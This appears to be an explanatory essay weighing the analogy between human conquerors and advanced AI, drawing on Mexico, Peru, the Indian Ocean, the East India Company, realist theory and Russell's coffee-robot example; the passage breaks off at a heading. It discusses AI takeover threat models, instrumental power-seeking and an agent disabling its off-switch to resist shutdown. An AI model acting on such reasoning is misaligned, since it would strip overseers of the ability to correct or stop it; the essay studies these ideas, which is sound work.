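# Differences between human conquerors and advanced AI, and whether they matter

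## What the comparison with conquest claims

In the best-known meetings between a stronger human group and a weaker one, the weaker group lost its land, its freedom or its life. According to the conquest analogy, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may come to have a similar advantage over humans, who may then lose in the same way. An online essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, develops the comparison at length. Its cases include Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, the British settlement of Australia and the European partition of Africa, with a future superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in the conqueror's place each time. The settlers in Australia, for example, seized land and reshaped the country while treating Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible, and on this view a superintelligence could come to treat human interests the same way.

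The physicist Stephen Hawking applied the same comparison to visitors from space. National Geographic's *Stephen Hawking* (2018) quotes his warning that meeting an advanced civilisation could go as it went for the Native Americans who met Columbus. Another version replaces the conquering nation with the human species. Humans dominate other animals through intelligence, so a more intelligent newcomer might dominate humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and others call it the second species argument. The Aztecs had no part in making Cortés, but the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that humans will control much of how they build and empower these new agents. He leaves open whether that control will be good enough.

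In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares advanced AI to a country. He asks the reader to suppose that 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear around 2027, and to advise a government on how to respond. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect because the motives of these "geniuses" could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. Most of the disagreement over the conquest analogy is about what motives AI would have.

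### Ability and motive

The analogy involves two claims: that a small party with better technology and strategy can defeat a much larger one, and that it will want to.

People who use the analogy often treat power and motive separately. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* has one section on unequal power and another on why systems with different aims would all seek power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, do the same in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to its online supplements, *Resources for Chapter 5* and *Resources for Chapter 6*, the fifth chapter covers what motive an AI would have for wiping humans out, and the sixth, titled "We'd Lose", covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight.

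In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky sets aside whether or why AI systems would attack and asks only whether an attack on all of humanity could succeed. He thinks it could, and that anyone who agrees should already be worried, even without knowing how an AI might form goals of its own, because people do not normally keep things around that could end civilisation if they tried.

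An AI's ability to take over would be a fair reason for caution, but it wouldn't show that the AI would do so. Passengers fly even though the pilot could kill everyone on board, because they have good reason to think pilots don't want to. A prediction of takeover has to show both that an AI could win and that it would try, and evidence for one does little to support the other. The question of how much Cortés and Pizarro owed to disease, local allies and luck is about ability. So is the pace of AI progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI will surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years if the trend of the past decade holds. The differences that optimists emphasize are nearly all about motive, and so bear on whether an AI that could win would try.

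### When a difference matters

Any two things differ in endless ways, so a list of differences between Pizarro and a computer program settles nothing without a way to tell which ones matter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of arguments from analogy. If a source *S* resembles a target *T* in certain known respects, and *S* has some further feature *Q*, then *T* probably has *Q* too, or something like it. In the conquest analogy, *S* is the meeting of strong and weak human groups, *T* is the meeting of AI and humanity, and *Q* is that the stronger side takes over. The argument can't be scored by adding a point for every similarity and subtracting one for every difference, because a real similarity or difference may have no bearing on the conclusion. For example, the relation "has the same colour as" among swans has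 the same logical structure as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments, but flocks of same-coloured swans give no reason to infer that congruent lines gather in groups.

According to the philosopher Mary Hesse, the features that two cases share must be causally connected, in the source case, to the feature one wants to infer. The argument also fails if the target lacks a property or causal relation that is essential to the source. A working rule for disanalogies follows if her account is amended to allow for substitute causes. The rule tests whether the cause of the historical outcome, or another cause with the same effect, is present in AI. A difference weakens the analogy only if the conclusion depended on the feature that differs.

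British courts have reasoned this way about ordinary accidents. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The maker could have foreseen that carelessness would hurt someone, and the customer had no chance to examine the drink first. In 1941 a court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair had caused a lift to collapse. A lift differs from a drink in obvious ways, but none of them had anything to do with why the ginger-beer maker was liable. The drinker could not inspect the drink because the bottle was sealed, and lift passengers cannot inspect the machinery because it is out of sight, but the effect is the same. The principle did not extend to a workman injured by a defective crane. A crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the workman had been able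 to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

With the amendment to Hesse, "or another with the same effect", the argument may need evidence beyond the conquests. Suppose that greed for gold drove the conquistadors, that AI has no such greed, and that somebody proposes a different motive that would lead an AI to act the same way. The conclusion may still hold, but the conquests no longer support it on their own, because the argument for the new motive needs separate evidence. The conquests then show only what tends to happen once a much stronger party has a reason to take over.

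It also matters how much the analogy is meant to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion probable from arguments that show only that it deserves consideration. When Thomas Reid listed the similarities between Earth and the other planets in 1785, he concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might hold living creatures. The claim that a powerful AI might treat humans as conquerors treated the conquered is similarly modest. The claim that it probably will is far stronger, and a difference between AI and conquerors can badly weaken it without refuting the modest claim.

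### From language model to agent

Applying the rule to AI takes some knowledge of how developers make it. The leading systems are built on language models, very large neural networks that produce text, which developers train in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads continue, using vast amounts of mostly human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why this teaches more than grammar. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs something like the method of multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them believes and wants. They call the characters that a model learns to portray in this way personas. In the second stage,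 post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the network to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less so. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think that this stage mainly selects and refines one of the personas already learned. Finally, someone runs the model as an agent. A surrounding program gives it a task and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, carries out the actions that the model writes, and returns the results as text, repeating this until the task is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that agents have improved substantially, completing longer tasks of many steps more reliably and with less human oversight.

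AI training looks little like a conquistador's upbringing, and Marks and colleagues describe it as quite unlike biological evolution or human learning. They also find the resulting assistants strikingly human-like, and they are unsure how completely their model explains the assistants' behavior. A process unlike human development can still produce something human-like, so we cannot infer an AI's motives solely from how it was made.

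### Three differences and the reply to them

Optimists point to three differences. The first is that AI has no evolved drives. Humans have urges for status and survival because ancestors with those urges left more descendants. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) attributes people's deepest intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every earlier example of it evolved.

AI also does not need land or bodies. Conquerors had people to feed and wanted estates, whereas software does not eat and could in principle leave fields and houses to the people who use them.

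A model that learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and is then trained further to behave decently, may end up with values close to human ones. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that neural networks already learn what human faces look like with very small errors, and suspects that they could learn values about as well.

The standard reply depends on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but people with very different ambitions all do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly any ambition.

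In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) accepts the first difference. An artificial mind need not care about food, injury, reputation or offspring, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He thinks an AI could have less human-like motives than an alien, since the alien would at least have evolved. Hawking's comparison with Columbus therefore suits aliens better than it suits AI. But an AI that only wanted to count sand would still have reasons to seek some of the things that conquerors wanted. If its goal extends into the future, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it will do better at that goal if it still exists. It has a similar reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, because a version of itself that no longer cared about sand would stop counting. More resources would help it count faster. Bostrom's general claim, which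 he calls instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, because those goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Several of these instrumental goals amount to power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes, including by removing other people's ability to interfere.

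Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" to describe behaviour. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, another supplement to their book, an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards it and adapts when obstacles appear, whether or not it feels anything. Their example, which Lawfare quotes in a review, is the chess program Stockfish. It guards its queen because this helps it win games, and nobody had to make it value queens for their own sake. They argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things in this sense.

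Of the three differences, this argument best answers the absence of evolved drives, because it never relied on them. Its answer to the absence of bodily needs depends on the facts about resources. Computers run on electricity and sit in buildings, and, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, humans dug enormous pit mines because metal is useful, without any inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres down. Goals that look compatible can therefore conflict over resources. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two goals conflict once there is too little energy for both projects.

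The reply is weakest against the point that AI is formed from human writing. Instrumental reasons depend on the final goal they serve, and an agent whose final goals include people's freedom and welfare would defeat part of its own purpose by overpowering them. The argument applies most strongly to a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals or behaviour that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Grace stresses that this is a question of degree, and nobody knows how far an AI's values can stray from human ones before the difference becomes dangerous. She also questions how single-mindedly such systems would pursue any goal. An AI that runs a supermarket chain might plan, forecast and bargain as a good manager does and still pass up the chance to seize power for the sake of profit, because it never learned to take every effective route to a goal.

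## What moved human conquerors: Mexico, Peru, the Indian Ocean and Bengal

Between 1519 and 1533, two Spanish expeditions that each landed with at most about 500 men brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. A few years earlier, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand soldiers had begun seizing ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, treats these campaigns as evidence that a small AI could take over the world without an enormous advantage. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

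### Three small armies

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people without permission from his superior, the governor of Cuba. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island and had more than 200,000 inhabitants, who called themselves the Mexica. Their ruler, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards in, and Cortés took him hostage. When a second Spanish force, twice the size of his own, came to arrest him, Cortés marched to the coast, defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Mexica drove him out of the city in the summer of 1520 with heavy losses. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The opposing force numbered 80,000 to 300,000. Tenochtitlan fell that August. The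 Spaniards later broke their treaties with their local allies.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men, during an epidemic and a civil war. He promised the emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, then ambushed his retinue in the town of Cajamarca and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him. He occupied the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals and ruled through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

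Afonso de Albuquerque had more soldiers than Cortés or Pizarro, more help from home and a narrower aim. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan the capture of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, so that nobody else could trade there. His opponents were far richer, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. He found local allies, but no plague or civil war helped him. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but he failed to take Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515, so Kokotajlo's claim that he completed the plan by 1513 puts it too early.

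Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. The warriors would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic skill that the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests, such as the Canary Islands. The conquistadors knew when they could get away with breaking their word, and how to persuade one local power to join them against another.

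He draws several lessons for AI. A takeover might need no new physical inventions, only better software for drones, hacking, military intelligence and persuasion. An AI could begin with little knowledge of the world, as Cortés began with little knowledge of Mexico. Several AI systems could compete fiercely with one another and still win, as the conquistadors did despite fighting among themselves throughout. He also suggests that the conflict could be between groups of humans rather than between humans and robots. One group with AI advisers could defeat another, and by the end the advisers could be the real rulers, using the humans who obeyed them to put down the rest.

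All of this concerns ability. Kokotajlo does not discuss why an AI would want to do what Cortés did.

### How far the history supports him

Historians disagree about how large the technological gap was. In *Burying the White Gods*, Townsend (2003) includes ships, navigation, horses, steel and printing presses as well as guns, and concludes that if Cortés had failed, some later expedition would have beaten the Mexica. Metal armour made the Spaniards nearly impervious to arrows, and three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. In his last campaign against Tenochtitlan, Cortés did not record a death among his own men until several weeks in. Hennessy (1993), in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors*, considers weapons less important. The early muskets were heavy, the cannons were slow to reload and vulnerable to rain, and some Spaniards exchanged their armour for the padded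 cloth that the Aztecs wore. He writes that much of the advantage disappeared once the strangeness had worn off.

Kokotajlo says that if he is wrong about the conquerors' superior cunning, his conclusion becomes stronger, because they won with fewer advantages. That follows only if their technological lead was as small as he believes. If Townsend is right, Mexico is poor evidence that a slight advantage is enough, and Kokotajlo's argument has to rely on Afonso, whose enemies also had gunpowder. But Afonso took ports and did not conquer the great empires.

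Some of the evidence for cunning is also suspect, because it comes from Cortés. He claimed to have arrested Moctezuma a week after reaching Tenochtitlan and to have ruled through him for more than five months. Townsend doubts that about 500 men with a single translator could have done this while they depended on the city for every meal. She thinks the arrest probably took place in April 1520, when the rival Spanish army landed and Cortés had nothing left to lose. He had a legal motive for claiming an earlier date. The Spanish king could annex only territories that submitted voluntarily or lost a just war, so it helped Cortés to report that Moctezuma had sworn allegiance before his people rebelled.

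The strongest objection from readers of Kokotajlo's essay was that the conquests were mostly due to disease, since people in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox and other diseases from across the Atlantic. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Moctezuma was dead and Cortés had fled. He adds that it struck Cortés's allies too, and that Cortés still had to fight his way back in against a huge and determined army. Townsend also notes that the diseases weakened both sides. But Hennessy calls disease the key factor, citing figures that show Mexico's population falling from 25 million in 1512 to 1.9 million by 1580, and Peru's from 10 million in 1530 to 1.5 million by 1590.

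Much of this disagreement is about timing. Most of those deaths came after the capitals had fallen, so they better explain how a few settlers kept Mexico than how Cortés took Tenochtitlan. In Peru the epidemic came first. It probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, setting off the war of succession that Pizarro exploited. The more disease decided the outcome, the weaker the conquests are as evidence of what skill and weapons can do.

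Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent histories and calls the question of how a few Spaniards defeated massive empires misleading. Tens of thousands of allied Indigenous soldiers did much of the fighting, and their leaders had their own purposes. The Totonacs and the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found them useful against the Mexica. According to a Publishers Weekly review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, an influential book by the historian Matthew Restall, he sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war. Dyck blames the persistence of the older picture partly on William Prescott, whose nineteenth-century histories present the conquest as the work of a few brave and resourceful Europeans. Kokotajlo later turned to Prescott when he read further on the subject.

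Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without allies, but she argues that technology kept the allies loyal. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first. They sued for peace after he had burned more than ten of their villages and they had learned that they could not protect their families from his horsemen.

Kokotajlo also argues that three such victories, won from one corner of Europe within a few decades, can't be luck, and that the conquistadors did not have a long list of failures. Hennessy's account includes quite a few failures and hard campaigns. Expeditions looking for El Dorado in Venezuela and Colombia failed because of thirst and poisoned arrows. Conquering Yucatán took 40 years of guerrilla war. The Chichimecs of northern Mexico also fought for 40 years, until the Spaniards switched from force to conciliation, and the Araucanians of southern Chile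 held out until the 1880s. Dyck adds Pedro de Alvarado's attempt on the northern Inca lands in 1534, which failed in the snows of the Andes. The centralised farming empires fell quickly, but elsewhere in the Americas colonists often could not work out who in a scattered society had the power to negotiate.

The comparison with AI is Kokotajlo's own, and none of the historians mentions AI. Their corrections narrow his claim to the idea that a small outside force can tip the balance in a divided region if it has an advantage that local powers want on their side. Of his scenarios, the best fit with this history is that human factions use AI advisers for their own purposes and find out later who has gained from the arrangement.

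### What the conquistadors wanted

The men who followed Cortés and Pizarro were investors as well as fighters. According to Financial History (2016), the early expeditions paid no wages, and members were partners who expected a share of the profits. The historian James Lockhart traced the occupations of 47 founders of Panama and found that only three had a military trade. The rest were merchants, clerks, tailors, carpenters, barbers and the like. Hennessy, drawing on Lockhart's *The Men of Cajamarca* (1972), finds just one professional soldier among the 168 Spaniards who captured Atahualpa. The leaders financed the conquests, the Crown took a fifth of the booty, and a man with a horse received a double share.

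The Spanish conquerors looked for gold first, but few wanted it for its own sake. Hennessy writes that they planned to make a fortune in the Indies, then go home to Spain and buy land and social standing. Those who stayed wanted workers. The Crown rewarded many of them with an *encomienda*, which Annenberg Learner explains as the right to command a group of Indians to work and pay tribute, in effect a system of slavery. In the early years labour mattered more to these men than land, because they did not intend to farm it themselves.

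Rank was a motive in its own right. During the Reconquest, the centuries of war in which Christian kingdoms took Spain from its Muslim rulers, commoners could rise into the nobility by fighting on horseback, and many conquistadors hoped to do the same overseas. Cortés and Pizarro became marquises, but the Crown ennobled very few others. Hennessy remarks that a man who cared more for honour than for money would have done better to join Spain's wars in Italy, where he could win glory against equals and be close to the source of patronage. Cortés considered going to Italy but chose not to. The desire for glory therefore doesn't fully explain why men went to Mexico.

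Cortés needed the king's favour for a more pressing reason. He had defied the governor of Cuba, which made him legally a traitor, and only a spectacular gift to the Crown was likely to save him. He moved fast because the governor might otherwise obtain the right of conquest. Such rivalry drove much of the expansion. Competing bands fought over Central America, and Pizarro's followers fought a civil war with those of his partner, Diego de Almagro, over the spoils of Peru. Leaders also launched new expeditions partly to get rid of discontented men. Afonso's ports served Portugal in a similar way by keeping competitors out.

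The role of religion is harder to judge. Lumen Learning's *The Spanish Conquest* quotes a soldier who said that he had come "to serve God and the king, and also to get rich". World History Encyclopedia warns modern readers against discounting the zeal to make converts, which was both a motive and an excuse, but adds that many in the lower ranks probably just wanted money.

Most of the goals on this list were instrumental rather than final. Gold, forced labour, royal favour and safety from other Spaniards were useful for getting other things, and an agent without human instincts could have reasons to want equivalents. The craving for status and the sexual violence throughout the conquests, which served no plan, look like products of evolved drives. Converting non-Christians was a goal that people had learned from their culture and held for its own sake, and it helped to justify conquest just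 as well as an inherited goal could.

For many of these men, however, the final goal was status. They wanted labour to get gold, and gold to gain standing in Spain. It is unclear how many would have sailed without that goal. The conquests can't settle the question, because every conquistador had inherited the same human drives. A non-human conqueror would be a better test, whatever biologists conclude about whether an urge to dominate comes with intelligence.

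### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company comes close to being a conqueror without inherited urges, since a company has no ancestors. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and its shareholders wanted dividends. If the Company conquered Bengal because conquest was profitable, then pursuing a goal unrelated to domination can lead to domination.

By the 1750s the Company had a fortified trading post at Calcutta, in Bengal, then one of the richest parts of India. It had strengthened the defences without the permission of the province's ruler, the nawab Siraj-ud-Daulah, partly because it feared the French, and its employees were abusing an exemption from customs duties. The nawab captured Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive, an officer of the Company, retook it, and on 23 June 1757 his force of about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, defeated the nawab's army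 of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey. Much of that army stood still. Its commander, Mir Jafar, and some of Bengal's leading bankers had conspired with Clive beforehand, and the Company made Mir Jafar the new nawab. When he could not keep up the payments he had promised, it replaced him. The Company won another victory at Buxar in 1764, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to tax the tens of millions of people in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa.

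The East India Company's owners had not set out to rule Bengal. In the 1680s earlier directors had wanted an English dominion in India and fought the Mughal Empire for it, but they lost badly. Later directors mostly saw war as an expense and repeatedly told their officials to avoid it. In the late 1760s they warned that each acquisition would lead to another, until they would have to subdue the whole country to feel safe. Clive had written to the elder William Pitt in 1759, urging the Crown to take over sovereignty. Chandra, a historian of the Company's government, reads that letter as showing both how easily Europeans could become the rulers of Bengal and how unfit the Company was for so large a dominion. In 1784 Parliament declared schemes of conquest in India repugnant to the wish, honour and policy of the nation, but the Company's territory kept growing.

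Profit explains part of this. Before Plassey, the Company shipped silver to Bengal to pay for cloth. Once it controlled Bengal's tax revenues, it could use them to buy the cloth instead. Force also protected its trading privileges from any nawab who might withdraw them, and kept the French out. A company interested only in profit could have reasoned its way to each of these steps.

Profit is a weaker explanation of the whole, though, because empire was often bad business for the shareholders. Armies were expensive, and by 1772 the Company was so short of money that it had to ask the government for a loan. Its officers, however, did reliably well. Clive took £234,000 from Mir Jafar after Plassey, then a large annual income from land in Bengal, and received a peerage after returning home. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, annexed so much territory that he appalled the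 directors, and London recalled him in 1805. Both were ambitious men thousands of miles from their employers, and an exchange of letters with London could take a year. Anyone who thinks that conquest needs a human appetite for power can cite them as examples.

So the Company is not a clean test. It had no instincts, but it acted only through people who had them, and their interests differed from the Company's. The case supports the more limited claim that the Company could acquire an Indian empire without being founded for conquest and without its directors wanting one. Trade gave it privileges to defend, defending them required soldiers, and paying the soldiers required revenue. We don't know how far this process would have gone with less greedy officers.

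### Human nature or insecurity

Scholars of international relations have a similar argument about states. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Hans Morgenthau traced the struggle for power to human nature. In his view, people want to dominate others, and the states they run do the same on a larger scale.

John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), reached an equally bleak conclusion without this premise. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every great power has some ability to hurt the others, that none can be certain what the others intend, that each wants to survive, and that each acts more or less rationally. Such a state has nobody to call for help, and a neighbour that is friendly today may not be friendly in ten years. Its best protection is to be much stronger than everyone else. Even a state that wants only to survive therefore has a reason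 to gain power whenever it can do so without unacceptable losses. Its neighbours can't be sure that survival is all it wants, so its gains give them a reason to do the same.

Both books are about states, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. Morgenthau's explanation of why states seek power, even if correct, would not apply to an AI with no inborn wish to dominate. Mearsheimer's could apply, because it requires only an agent that wants to survive and cannot trust those around it. His explanation closely resembles instrumental convergence, with the danger coming from other agents.

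The two theories are hard to tell apart because they mostly predict the same behaviour and people run every state on record. Bengal fits both. The directors' warning that they would find no safety short of subduing the whole country anticipates Mearsheimer's argument by more than two centuries, while Clive's fortune fits Morgenthau's. Other scholars accept Mearsheimer's starting point but reject his conclusion. Kenneth Waltz, for example, thought that a state that grabs too much power frightens the others into combining against it, so a state concerned with its safety should often stop expanding before that happens.

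Mearsheimer's first assumption also fails for current AI. A language model runs on computers that somebody owns, under enforced laws, so there is an authority above it. His argument would apply more strongly to an AI that had escaped this control or expected to. But whereas a state's worst enemies are other states, the people most able to shut down an AI are the ones in charge of it, so an AI that wanted to survive could see them as the main threat.

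### Conquerors who needed their subjects

The human record may be too comforting in one respect. The Spaniards in Mexico and Peru had a strong interest in keeping the Indians they conquered alive, because an *encomienda* was worth nothing without them. The East India Company needed people in Bengal to grow crops, weave cloth and pay taxes. An AI whose machines could do all the work would have no such interest in humans, although what it would still need from the Earth is a separate question.

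Hennessy's comparison of the colonies shows how much the settlers' aims can matter. Settlers in Spanish America wanted labour, so they absorbed the Indigenous population into a brutal economy. Those in New England wanted land for family farms and had no place for the Indigenous population. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a 2026 post whose author was reading partly with AI in mind, makes a related comparison between the Māori of New Zealand and the Aboriginal peoples of Australia. Both suffered terribly under British colonization, but the Māori kept more of their land, culture and legal standing. They had acquired firearms through trade, built sophisticated fortifications and had chiefs with whom the British could sign a treaty. They were also more valuable as trading partners. The author acknowledges not being a historian, but it is plausible that a weaker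 people does better if it is more valuable to the stronger side intact and can inflict serious losses on an attacker.

The conquerors' need for labour gave the conquered little protection, because a conqueror needs a workforce only until he finds a replacement, and he can treat it abominably in the meantime. The Spaniards needed workers in the Caribbean as badly as anywhere, but the population collapsed, and they responded by raiding other islands and coasts for slaves and then by importing Africans. When famine killed huge numbers of people in Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the East India Company kept collecting its revenue.

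Conscience also restrained some conquerors, though late and unevenly. In 1550 the Spanish Crown suspended further conquests while theologians and jurists at Valladolid debated whether they were just. The British settled New Zealand some 50 years after Australia, when a religious and humanitarian movement had made the treatment of Aboriginal people an embarrassment, and the 2026 post gives this as one reason why the Māori got a treaty. This history could count for either side, because the scruples were real but in most places came after the land was taken or the people were gone. Whether an AI would have anything like such scruples depends on what it learns.

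### The Mexica did not build the Spaniards

People are making AI, whereas Cortés arrived uninvited from elsewhere. Carlsmith pointed to this difference, and it is the one that counts most in humanity's favour. Moctezuma had no say in what the Spaniards wanted. He didn't know how many more would come or what authority they represented, and he could find out what they would do in his capital only by letting them in. AI developers train a model, can test it in thousands of trial situations before they give it any power, and can decide not to release it.

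Critics of the conquest analogy add that it encourages a hopelessness that the facts don't justify. Diplomacy could not save people whose conquerors had already decided to take what they had, but decisions about AI are still open, and a public that thinks it is doomed is less likely to demand good ones. This is a sound objection to fatalism. The 2026 post on colonisation suggests how few options the Mexica had by comparison. Even with five centuries of hindsight, its author cannot say what Moctezuma should have done. Killing Cortés might have gained time or brought a worse army, and an early alliance might have saved lives, as Tlaxcala's perhaps did.

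The objection is weaker against the claim that people might lose control of something they have made. The East India Company is a closer parallel to that than Cortés. Englishmen created it, wrote its charter, chose its directors and appointed its officers, and they could dismiss any of them. They still failed to keep it out of conquest, because its officers in India knew more than London did, acted faster, and had aims that their instructions did not mention. An AI developer has better tools than an eighteenth-century director relying on letters that were six months old, but it may have to supervise something that works much faster than Clive did.

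London eventually recovered some control over the Company. According to the reference page *1784 India Act*, the Act separated trading from ruling and set up a government board that could see all the Company's papers and give its directors orders. It came 27 years after Plassey and did not give Bengal back. In 1793 Parliament passed *An Act for continuing in the East India Company*, which let the Company keep possession of the British territories in India, along with its exclusive trade.

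## The coffee robot: a dispute over whether AI needs a drive to dominate

History can't show whether conquest requires an inherited urge to dominate, but psychologists and computer scientists have argued directly about that urge. Their best-known exchange took place in the comments under a Facebook post in September 2019 and centered on the example of a robot that fetches coffee.

### Intelligence and ambition

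In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which must itself come from elsewhere. He thinks human despots got their goals from natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He finds it telling that many people who predict an AI takeover never imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

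His book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) applies this to the conquest analogy. An extract in Popular Science, *We're told to fear robots*, compares the analogy to a fear that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will swoop down and carry off our cattle. Pinker argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because evolution is a competition. A designed system, he says, could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He concludes that no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors". Pinker also thought there was plenty of time, since he knew of no project to build a general-purpose AI. That claim is now out of date, but his point about motives does not depend on it.

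The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then led AI research at Facebook, added evidence from animals in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win rank and mates, but that it no more creates that drive than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species fight over females, so Zador and LeCun infer that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that AI never needed to evolve a survival instinct.

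The evidence from elephants is more mixed than this. Gautam and Vidya (2023), in *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, observed female elephants on a grassland in southern India where grass was roughly three times as abundant as in the nearby forest. When groups from different clans met there, 84 of 92 encounters involved contests such as pushing or driving the others off their food. An earlier study had followed three clans through a neighbouring forest for three years and recorded one such encounter. Crowding on the grassland may explain part of the difference. *Strategies of protected area use by Asian elephants* supports Zador and LeCun on hierarchy, since females in another population constantly split up and regroup, which makes a pecking order hard to enforce. Still, elephants with presumably the same instincts were far more quarrelsome where there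 was more food to compete for.

LeCun later told TIME, in *Yann LeCun*, that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. That fits the females much better than the males. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* reports that 81% of the males researchers had followed for at least five days at one site bore wounds from other orangutans. *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* pooled the human studies and found only a weak association between people's usual testosterone levels and their aggression. Altering testosterone levels in experiments had an even weaker effect, which was not statistically significant.

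None of these corrections ties dominance to intelligence, so the main claim stands. Russell, on the other side of the dispute, accepts it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He and Pinker both start from the premise that intelligence does not supply goals, which they trace to David Hume. Russell writes that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. But he also concludes from this premise that intelligence will not correct a bad goal, which is a less comfortable conclusion than Pinker's.

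### A robot with no interest except coffee

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds complained that LeCun had never answered the argument about instrumental goals. Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with making money. Russell then offered a simpler case, recorded in the transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

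Russell's example is a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that lead to new situations with known probabilities and rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee therefore includes pressing the button. The agent has no built-in hatred, survival instinct or desire for power, and Russell called the result a simple mathematical observation.

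The same reasoning applies to a less violent robot that can only disable its own off-switch. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1, nothing else has any value, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected value of 0.90. If disabling the switch carries a 2% risk of damage that makes the robot fail, disabling it has an expected value of 0.98. A robot that picks the option with the higher expected value will therefore disable its switch, even though its only motive is to fetch the coffee.

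If *p* is the chance of shutdown and *c* the chance that tampering ruins the task, tampering makes the robot more likely to complete the task whenever *p* is greater than *c*. Russell could write "however small" because pressing the button in his model cannot ruin the task.

### LeCun's five replies

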